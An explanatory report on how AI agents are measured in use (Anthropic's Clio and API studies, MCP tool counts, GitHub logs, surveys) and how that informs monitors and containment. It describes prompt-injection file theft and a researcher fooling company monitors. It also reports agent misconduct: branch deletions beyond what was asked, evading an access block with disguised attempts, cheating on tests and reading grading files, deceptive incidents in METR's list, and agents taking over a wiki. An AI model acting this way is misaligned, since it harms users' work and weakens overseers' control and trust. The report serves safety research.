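# Measuring How AI Systems Behave and Are Used Before Designing Monitoring and Containment

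## Capability, behaviour, use and the target of a safeguard

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. Programmers were the first to use agents at scale. In early 2026, software engineering made up nearly half of all tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) among Anthropic's customers, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). An agent that can repair a program can also delete it or send its passwords to a stranger, so developers use safeguards that monitor what an agent does or limit what it can reach. To design these safeguards well, developers have to know something about how the agent acts and how people use it. They may measure these things or simply assume them.

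Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a programmer's computer and works on the programmer's files. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to prevent harm from such a system. The simplest one in Claude Code is the approval prompt, which asks the user to allow a command before the agent runs it. A *monitor* is a person or program that reviews an agent's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, and flags or stops some of the actions. For example, a program might read each command before it runs and block any that would upload a file of passwords. *Containment* means limits on what a system can reach. A coding agent inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, might be able to change files in the project folder but not open a network connection. The *target* of a safeguard is the kind of event its designer wants to prevent or detect. The target of the program that blocks uploads is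 secrets leaving the machine, and the sandbox's network rule can have the same target.

Monitoring and containment fail differently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for everything an agent can reach: its tools, its permissions and the systems it can talk to. Containment shrinks that space. A monitor leaves it unchanged and is meant to detect bad actions within it. It will make some errors, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes of all probabilistic defences. Containment doesn't depend on judging each action, but it helps only if the designer drew the boundary in the right place.

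### What a system can do, what it does, and what people do with it

A designer deciding where to draw a safeguard's boundary can draw on three kinds of information about an agent. Capability is what the system can do under favourable test conditions. Behaviour is what it does, in tests or in service. Use is what people do with it: who they are, what work they give it, which tools they connect and how closely they watch it. Suppose the designer worries that a coding agent will find and use a password it was never given. A capability test shows whether the agent can do this. Only records of its behaviour show how often it does so unasked, and only usage data show how many people run it unsupervised on machines where passwords are left exposed.

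Developers and researchers often use capability as a proxy for behaviour and use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, distinguishes an agent's capability (its score on tests) from its autonomy (the degree to which it acts without the user's involvement), but observes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests. A designer who knows only an agent's capability score cannot tell which safeguards it needs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. Such an agent may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable in a process that nobody checks, even though its capability is the same in both settings.

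A capability score also depends partly on what a model tends to do. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. Cheating meant exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task ruled out, and the evaluators detected it more often than in any other public model they had tested with the same standard agent software.

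Anthropic's study of agent use, published on 18 February 2026, includes a comparison that shows how much capability and use can differ, and how easily readers can misjudge the difference. The capability measure is METR's time horizon, which METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, it was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026).

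The length of a Claude Code turn is a measure of use. A turn starts when the agent begins to work and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes.

The five-hour and 45-second figures measure different things. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, while the 45 seconds is the median length of a Claude Code turn. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a task of 4 hours 49 minutes in about 41 minutes, almost exactly the length of the longest Claude Code turns. METR publishes no exact speed, so this is only an illustration, but the choice of units alone could explain the gap between METR's figure and the longest turns. The conditions also differ, because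 in METR's tests no human intervenes and nothing real is at stake, whereas in Claude Code the agent stops to ask questions and the user interrupts. A turn need not be a whole task, and its length does not show whether the work succeeded. The median turn is short mostly because people ask for many small things.

Anthropic nevertheless concludes that users grant agents less latitude than the agents could handle, although it says in a footnote that it is not trying to draw conclusions across the two metrics. It is safer not to draw them. The usage data alone support the conclusion better. The longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, and they grew smoothly, whereas one would expect jumps at each new model release if capability were the only limit. Evidence from outside Anthropic also shows people restricting how long agents run on their own. *The Hierarchy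 of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues (2025), in which 68% of agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a human had to step in.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, the technology commentator Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's work with AI. He finds that the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment, and the benchmark estimates are projected from a general capability index. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the code, while an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for a tenfold difference would still leave the benchmark estimates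 three or four times longer than the figures from staff work.

Anthropic's February figures cover one model and one product over one winter, and both the capability measurements and the way the product is used have changed since. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out on 20 November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In Claude Code, the longest turns had already shortened a little after mid-January, as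 the number of users doubled within weeks. In August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automatic monitor replaced the user's approvals by default in new sessions on most individual and team plans, which lets the agent work for longer without stopping.

### Four causes of one deleted branch

The same dangerous action can have different causes, so measuring how often an agent takes it does not show why. Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) lists four causes: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

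Programmers keep parallel lines of work in branches. Remote branches are stored on a shared server, so deleting one may destroy a colleague's work. In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic counts this as overeager behaviour, in which an agent pursues the user's goal by steps the user did not authorise. A monitor that looks for hostile intent would miss this case, because the deletion looks like ordinary problem-solving. It helps to check the action against the user's own words, either with a program or with an approval prompt that names the branches.

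That check fails if the user has told the agent to delete its own test branch when it finishes, and the agent mistakes someone else's branch for its own and deletes it. The command fits the instruction, so a monitor that reads only instructions and commands has no basis for flagging it. The monitor needs facts about the repository, such as who created the branch and whether anyone has work on it. A backup would also help. By August 2026, Anthropic had begun giving its monitor the current state of the repository before commands that could discard unsaved work.

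An agent might delete a branch because of a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a file. Checking whether the agent owns the branch does little to prevent this, since the attacker may well choose one that it does own. The relevant safeguards are a filter on incoming text and narrow permissions that prevent a hijacked agent from deleting anything important.

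A misaligned model has a goal of its own. It might delete the branch to hide traces of something it did earlier, then give a convincing explanation. A monitor that reads the explanation may be misled, so Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from the monitor in auto mode. To guard against misalignment, a designer wants limits that hold whatever the agent's motives, and perhaps a second monitor that reads the model's reasoning, which can reveal a bad purpose behind a routine-looking action. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see misalignment as a cause in practice, although it tests every model for it before release.

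A designer needs to know why an agent took an unwanted action in order to predict what else it might do. Anthropic says the defence in each of the four cases is to block the action, and a server rule against deleting branches would have stopped all four. But the rule would also have stopped every deletion that users wanted, and it would not have prevented other actions with the same cause. An agent under an attacker's control that cannot delete a branch may be able to send out a file instead, while an agent that has merely confused two branches will not.

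Incidents are harder to sort by cause than the list suggests. Anthropic's post attributes the real deletion to a misinterpreted instruction, which sounds as much like an honest mistake as overeagerness. Deciding between them would require the full sequence of the agent's steps and some idea of what the user wanted. The list also omits users who direct the agent to do harm, whether from malice or carelessness. Anthropic's account of how it contains Claude divides the risks differently and includes these users. If a user ordered the deletion of a colleague's work, the check against the user's words would allow it.

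### How a safeguard misses its target

A safeguard can work exactly as designed and still prevent nothing, because the event it was built for occurs in a place or form the designer did not expect.

A team might spend a year on a monitor for agents that sabotage their users when no sabotage occurs and overeager deletions happen every week. The monitor may still be justified, because some events are bad enough to guard against even if they are rare, and a few months without an incident are weak evidence about rare events. But the team has to deal with false alarms and has less time to work on preventing the deletions.

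The event a safeguard targets may also occur in a form the safeguard does not block. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a sealed environment with a rule that let data go only to approved destinations, which was meant to prevent the theft of a user's files. An outside party then reported to Anthropic that an attacker could send files out through Anthropic's own service, which was an approved destination because the product needs it to function. The files could therefore be stolen without breaking the rule.

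A safeguard can also fail because it is not running where the event occurs. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips approval prompts, so improving the wording of those prompts would not protect anyone in these sessions. One safeguard can also block another. The sealed environment that contained the Claude Cowork agent also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their employees' machines.

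Finally, the person who should stop the event may approve it. In a study for Anthropic, a research vendor showed 1,053 paid testers a single clearly dangerous command among the ordinary approval prompts of a coding session, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Real users may refuse more often, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. But the refusal rate would have to be much higher before a designer could treat the prompt as a reliable barrier.

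Capability scores would not have revealed any of these failures. Records of system behaviour can show that an event is absent or takes an unexpected form, and records of how people work can show that a safeguard is switched off or that its human reviewer has stopped reading. Capability tests are still useful because records cover only existing systems and conditions, and a stronger model may do things that no log yet contains.

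The question is whether the people who build monitors and containment for AI systems base their designs on data about what those systems do and how people use them. Answering it requires examining how developers collect such data, what they miss, and what has happened when they built a safeguard on an assumption instead. It also requires considering whether measurement should come first when the systems change within months and some harms would be too serious to delay safeguards against.

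## Collecting data on how AI systems are used

Every request to a commercial AI model passes through the provider's servers, so the provider has the fullest record of how people use the model. Outsiders can study what developers publish, such as the tools they write for agents, or ask developers directly. These methods count different things, and their estimates of agent use in finance, for example, range from a few percent to 44%.

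### A provider's own traffic

People tell AI systems private things and send them millions of messages a day, so a provider can't simply have its staff read the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's alternative, in which a language model reads the conversations and analysts see only summaries of large groups of them.

Clio first has a model read each conversation and answer questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. The model is told to leave out private details. If a user writes that the checkout page of her bakery's website keeps crashing, the model might describe the task as "fix a checkout page on a shop website". Clio then turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm groups these embeddings into clusters. It assigns each embedding to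 the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.

Next, Clio drops every cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining cluster, a model reads some of the conversations and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that could still identify a person or a small organisation. Analysts get a map of the clusters, which they can sort by size, language and other attributes. They can see that many people want help with checkout pages without seeing who those people are.

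Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations it had generated on topics fixed in advance. Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio gets the proportions of common topics right. But artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the clustering can go wrong on rare topics. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, Anthropic found no private information in the final clusters. Outside researchers have since studied how to extract such information from summaries like these in *CLIOPATRA* (2026). A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which is hardly an obstacle for a provider.

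Usage data of this kind can show where a monitor goes wrong. Anthropic monitors conversations with classifiers that flag those that may break its rules. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how worrying they were, then compared the average score in each cluster with the share of conversations that the classifiers flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. However, the classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with job applications, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information, as well as combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A designer who had only a list of imagined misuses would be unlikely to test a monitor on Dungeons & Dragons. Because the scores also came from a model, the comparison can't reveal mistakes that the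 scoring model and the classifiers both make.

Anthropic also used Clio in October 2024, when it released a model that could operate a computer desktop. The company had tested the model beforehand but did not expect to have thought of every risk, so it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which the model operated a computer and used the results to refine its safeguards. For safety work like this, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. The published results keep the minimums, so they leave out uses that involve only a few people.

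Even the internal version of Clio covers what people type but not what they do afterwards. It cannot establish what they intend or prove that a kind of misuse is absent. The published 2024 results came only from individual users of Anthropic's chat service, excluding business customers and everyone who used the API, the interface through which companies build their own products on Anthropic's models.

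Anthropic's agent study of February 2026 filled part of that gap. The company drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API traffic and used its model, Claude, to assess each call based on the developer's instructions and the conversation up to that point. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

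Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. When its researchers checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes found a human where there was none. For example, an agent that checks website comments for abuse receives messages written by people, so its transcript seems to include a human even though nobody is supervising the agent. Errors of this kind can only push the 73% up. The bound is less firm than it sounds, however, because a customer's employees might review the agent's work in another program that Anthropic can't see, which would make the estimate too low.

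A human who was "involved in some way" did not necessarily approve the action. Humans had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who let agents run with fewer approvals.

The API data consist of single calls because a customer's agent does a job by sending a long series of separate requests, and Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same job. It can see an agent delete a file, but not whether the agent made a backup ten minutes earlier. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the company can link its requests and follow a session from start to finish. The drawback is that Claude Code is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming.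 A later Anthropic study also used Claude Code data, covering about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

Sampling by call also affects the percentages. A coding agent that edits files 200 times has 200 chances to enter the sample, while an agent that sends one payment has one. Part of software's large share may therefore reflect how many steps programming takes. Although 0.8% is a small share, it amounts to about 8,000 apparently irreversible actions in the sample alone. However, Claude could not distinguish real actions from tests, and Anthropic believes that many of the most alarming clusters were security evaluations. In one such cluster, agents planted hidden code to steal API keys (the credentials that let a program use an online service).

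### Public traces

Researchers outside the AI companies have no such traffic to sample. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, looked instead at the tools developers publish for agents. Most of these tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that gives an agent access to something, such as a calendar or a web browser, usually through several tools. A calendar server might have one tool for reading appointments and another for adding them.

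Stein searched GitHub, the main website where programmers share code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. He removed duplicates and unrated entries and had a language model discard anything that was not a working server with clearly described tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The model then sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending money. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples of 100 items each without seeing the model's answers, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time.

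Stein also obtained monthly download counts for 3,854 of the servers from the two main registries of software packages. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% overall, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Stein also separated narrow tools, which work with one service, from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose downloads involved tools that can act. This matters for containment because a designer cannot list everything a browser can do, as they could for a calendar tool.

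These counts are doubtful measures of use. The number of published tools shows what developers thought worth building, but many of those tools may have no users. Downloads are a closer measure, and they give quite different results. Action tools made up 36% of published tools but 65% of downloads. However, downloads count installations rather than how often a tool is called. A team that sets up a fresh virtual machine for every task may download the same server hundreds of times, while another team installs it once and calls it all year. Servers that run remotely need no download. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

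The registries also count downloads of servers, not of individual tools, so Stein assumed that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. Under that assumption, if a server has one tool for reading and three for writing, three-quarters of its use counts as action, even if agents only read with it. On one of the two registries, 13 servers accounted for 79% of downloads, so a mistake about any of them would greatly affect the totals.

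Smithery records how often the servers it makes available are used, which provides a rough check on the download data. Software tools accounted for 80% of uses there, compared with 90% of downloads in the main data, so downloads seem to overrepresent programmers somewhat. The direction of the trend towards action is more credible than its size. The trend came mainly from tools for controlling browsers and computers, and the way Stein counted bundled tools is unlikely to explain all of it.

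Coding agents also leave public traces. They may sign their changes, give branches recognisable names or leave configuration files in a project. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) used these signs to detect more than 50 agents on GitHub, but users can switch the signs off, so such counts are minimums. A follow-up on newly created projects, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), found agents everywhere in its sample but estimated that a significant amount of their activity went undetected.

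By late 2026, researchers could also study whole sessions without a provider's help, at least for one agent. When a programmer gives a task to GitHub's Copilot agent in a public project, GitHub displays the log. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 of these sessions from 40,565 projects, up to the end of September 2026. The logs contain the request, the agent's written reasoning and 28.5 million tool calls. They include failed sessions, which are hard to find elsewhere. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) also published complete records of real coding sessions, but only from programmers who installed a logging tool and chose to save its output. Richards and colleagues argue that this biases the collection towards successes.

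A per-call rate is a poor guide to what happens in whole sessions. The sessions that Richards and colleagues collected averaged 45.6 tool calls each. As an illustration, applying Anthropic's figure of 0.8% irreversible calls, which describes different agents, to sessions of that length gives about 0.36 irreversible calls per session. Those calls might be spread thinly, so that roughly one session in three contains one, or they might be bunched in a handful of sessions. Someone designing an approval prompt for irreversible actions needs to know which is the case, because users would see the prompt regularly in the first case but in very few sessions in the second.

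Counts from public logs can also give a false picture of use. Sessions in the GitHub data rose sharply for two weeks from late November 2025, apparently because GitHub briefly recorded requests for code review as agent sessions. The number of sessions per day later fell from about 3,000 in April 2026 to about 840 in September, and the logs do not show whether people were using agents less or had moved to other products. Counting finished work can be misleading too, because several proposals may represent one task. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), which covers 7,581 sets of changes proposed by the same agent, found in a close reading of 20 of them that developers often assign one problem to the agent several times to explore different solutions.

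The larger gap is use outside public view. Richards and colleagues left out private projects and agents that run on programmers' own machines. Among public projects, they covered only those with at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), and only about 2% of those had used the agent. They note that Microsoft researchers have analysed 13.5 million conversations with coding agents in real use but published only aggregate results.

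### Asking the people who build agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked teams why they built their agents the way they did, something that traffic and public traces cannot show. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full production and six in pilot use. They began with large technology companies in their own professional network and widened the group as they learned more. They also ran a 47-question online survey, which they advertised through a conference and an online course at Berkeley, an industry meetup and social media.

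The survey drew 306 valid responses, but its main results come from only the 86 that described agents in production or pilot use. These results include the finding, mentioned earlier, that most agents ran for at most ten steps at a time. Every question was optional, so some results are based on even fewer answers.

Teams told Pan and colleagues in interviews that they had deliberately given up some capability to keep their agents reliable and under control, which helps explain the short runs. A designer who saw only usage logs might conclude that these agents were too weak to run for longer. Several teams released their agents to their own employees first, because mistakes would do less harm there and people could catch them. In the survey, 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents' work, so a safeguard that assumes automatic tests exist would not suit most of them.

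Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas, that some companies' policies kept them from taking part, and that the survey respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own networks. The study also set out to examine successful agents, so it probably missed many teams that abandoned an agent after an accident. And developers can describe how they designed a system without knowing exactly how it behaves. An engineer may report that the agent stops every ten steps for a human check, but the survey can't show whether anyone reads what the agent has done.

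The effect of these choices is clearest when the methods address the same question, which is how agents' work divides between software and finance.

| Source | What it counts | Software | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tool calls through one provider's API | Nearly 50% | A few percent at most |
| Stein | Published tools | 67% | 18%, including business management and customer service |
| Stein | Downloads of servers | 90% | 5%, including business management and customer service |
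| Pan and colleagues | Deployed agents, each of which can count in several fields | 48% (technology) | 44% (finance and banking) |

These figures can all be right. A bank may run one agent that makes a few calls a day, while a software company's agents make thousands. The bank's agent counts as one deployed agent in a survey but barely appears in a sample of calls. Pan and colleagues' 44% is also rough, because it comes from 69 answers, which alone leaves a margin of about 12 percentage points either way. Four of the study's authors worked at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, and their contacts may have raised the share from finance. The survey is the better starting point for estimating how many organisations need a safeguard for financial agents, while the call data are the better guide to how much activity a monitor would have to process.

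### What each method reveals about agents that send payments

Suppose a designer is building safeguards for agents that send payments. In its API traffic, Anthropic found a cluster of calls in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude gave the cluster an average of 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Some customers may therefore want agents to move money with very little supervision, so the designer can't count on a person approving each payment. But Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades went through or whether they were simulated. Looking at single calls would also miss an agent that split one large payment into ten small ones, which matters if the main safeguard is a limit on payment size. According to Stein, providers probably do not monitor the highest-stakes uses at all.

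The published tools show what kinds of payment agents could make. Stein, whose project was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, had a model grade each MCP server on a scale from 0 to 4:

- 0: no payment function
- 1: reads payment information, such as invoices
- 2: creates a payment request or link but does not pay
- 3: pays through another company, such as PayPal
- 4: sends money directly, for example in cryptocurrency

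The number of servers that could carry out payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The grades affect how safeguards should be designed, because a payment company can refuse a suspicious transfer and sometimes reverse one, but a cryptocurrency transfer is usually final. At level 4, safeguards therefore have to stop a bad transfer before the money leaves.

Tool data can also reveal new uses before surveys do. A server that gave agents a wallet at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, appeared on GitHub in January 2025, three months before the official version, and Stein notes that surveys had still not picked up such wallets. However, the grading can miss payments made through general-purpose tools. The instructions for the grading model give a server that can run any command on a computer as an example of level 0, because payments are not its purpose. An agent that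 controls a computer could still fill in the payment form on a website, and a designer who guarded only the specialised payment tools would miss it.

Surveys and interviews are slower, but developers could tell the designer whether the agent has a spending limit, who has to approve a payment above it, and who bears the loss if the money goes to the wrong place. Neither of the other sources contains this information. Pan and colleagues' finance figure does not include these details either. An agent in "finance and banking" may only summarise documents and never access an account.

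With all three, the designer would have a fair idea of who runs payment agents, what the agents can do and how closely people supervise them. The designer would still not know the base rate, which is the share of payments that the user did not want, and could not estimate how many of a monitor's alarms would be false without it. Measuring it requires recording the payments agents make and comparing them with what their users asked for.

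## Recording what systems do, and what the records miss

Measuring what agents do starts with the session log, which most agent software already writes. Like the GitHub logs described earlier, it records a trajectory, the full sequence of an agent's steps on one task.

A session log lists an agent's commands but not everything those commands set off. If an agent runs a script that backs up a project folder and also uploads the user's passwords, the log contains only the command that started the script. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder that runs outside the agent. The agent works in an isolated environment, and the recorder logs its network traffic and its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. The recorder also logs these for every program the agent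 starts, so the upload would appear.

Bühler and colleagues ran an agent on 77 tasks, three times each, with three recent models, and recorded its system calls. Among the tasks the agent passed all three times, it also did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the files that contained the grading tests in 7%. A developer who kept only the test results would have counted all of these as ordinary successes. The recording did not slow the agent noticeably. But system calls can show that a program opened a file of passwords without showing whether the user wanted it to, so someone still has to compare the record with the request. A provider also can't easily record system calls on a customer's computer.

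### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI uses a model to read the trajectories of the coding agents its staff use. These agents can access some of the company's systems and inspect the code behind its safeguards. OpenAI described the monitor in March 2026, and *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) summarises that account.

The monitor runs on OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads the whole conversation after each session ends, including the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules. It categorises any suspicious case, rates its severity and alerts the teams that investigate, all within 30 minutes of the session ending. People see only the sessions that appear problematic, which keeps the rest private.

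Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from OpenAI's own tests. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own goal.

The monitor mostly found overeager behaviour. In one case, an agent was refused access to something and tried several ways around the restriction, some of which disguised what it was doing, before settling on an approach that complied. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this. After it changed the wording, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. Without these records, the company might have blamed the model and never looked at the instructions.

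The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. This suggests that staff reports alone miss many problems, since someone has to notice a problem and decide to report it. The overlap is weaker evidence of how much the monitor misses. Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate the number of hidden cases, but only if the lists miss cases independently. That condition may not hold here, because an agent that hid its actions well could escape both employees and the monitor.

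OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the monitor's false-negative rate on real traffic, which is the share of harmful actions the monitor misses. The monitor performed perfectly in a separate test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI notes that this test is easier for the monitor than real work in several respects.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which draws on a brief outside look at the monitors large AI companies use, says that they caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, a monitor that also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. A model that has to plan in writing leaves such notes in its log, so METR concluded that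 current models would find it very hard to evade monitoring in this way.

### Lists of incidents

A company's monitor covers only that company, but METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from several. METR began the collection for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The collection contains 44 incidents in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR scores each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five incidents involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

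Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. These counts are a poor measure of how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 solutions in its tests that it judged to be cheating, and chose the 18 that looked most interesting in a quick review. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models, and the other three from an OpenAI post. None come from Google's or Meta's public documents, which may reflect what companies publish more than how their models behave.

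METR observes that no agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That means ordinary tools could have prevented much of the harm so far. But an incident can enter the collection only if somebody caught it, so an agent that erased its traces well enough would not appear there. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

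Some researchers look for incidents without relying on the companies. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) proposes a way to detect scheming from publicly available material, because behaviour in staged tests may not occur in the real world. Public traces can reveal cases that a company has not disclosed. In September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki where OpenAI's agents had been writing. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Fortune (2026) reported that the company did not say what it had known or when.

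The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. Better logs would make the lists longer and more comparable. But to calculate an incident rate, a researcher also needs to know how many agents were working, for how long, and on what tasks.

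### Following agents as a cohort

Epidemiologists solved a similar problem for human health by following a defined group of people over time. In the Nurses' Health Study, researchers enrolled American nurses in 1976, asked them every two years about habits such as smoking, and recorded who later fell ill. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) proposes studying agents the same way.

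In their design, each agent counts as a person and its underlying model as its genes, which several agents can share. The number of tasks an agent has completed takes the place of age. Researchers give every agent the same tasks in the same order but do not tell it how to behave, for the same reason that nobody assigned the nurses to smoke. An agent told to be curious would only show that it follows instructions. The researchers log every action, score it by rules they fixed in advance, and test whether a behaviour makes a later event more likely.

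Jiang and Colditz tried the design on 200 agents built on nine models. Each agent did 18 data-analysis tasks in a sandbox, and they told it which files it needed. They counted opening another file in the task folder as curiosity, and going beyond the folder as probing, for example by searching the system or trying something the environment blocked. Curiosity occurred in 834 of the 3,600 tasks (23%) and probing in 641 (18%).

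An agent that had been curious earlier in a task was more likely to probe later. Its odds of probing (the chance that it would probe divided by the chance that it wouldn't) were 1.96 times those of an agent that had never been curious, after adjustment for the model, the task and how far into the task the agent was. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.08 to 3.55, so the effect could be large or very small. If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would prevent about a quarter of the probing.

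That "if" matters when designing a safeguard. An agent that can't work out how to do its task might, for that reason, both open spare files and then search the rest of the machine. Locking the spare files would then stop the agent from opening them but wouldn't reduce the searching. Jiang and Colditz accept that they can't rule out explanations like this. Doing so would take an experiment in which only some agents have access to the spare files.

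The change over time may be more useful to a designer. Curiosity fell from 32% of tasks among the first six to 19% among the later twelve, while probing stayed between 17% and 19% throughout. Someone who tracked only curiosity, the milder behaviour, might conclude that the agents were settling down and relax the limits on them.

In a second study, which followed 106 agents through 20 tasks each, agents that checked their data made fewer mistakes, though the effect was modest. When two agents built on the same model did the same task, one got it right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. A safeguard based on a few runs of a model could therefore rest on an unrepresentative sample, even if the model and the task stay the same.

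Jiang and Colditz say their results show what the design can estimate, not how deployed agents behave. How often agents probed in the sandbox depends on the tasks the researchers chose and on how much there was to find outside the folder. Researchers could apply the method to deployed agents, where the rates would mean more, but they would lose the advantage of identical tasks.

### What zero detected cases can establish

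Probing was common enough to count. The events that worry safety researchers most are much rarer, and the usual count is zero, as OpenAI reported for its highest severity level. A count of zero still provides information about how often these events occur.

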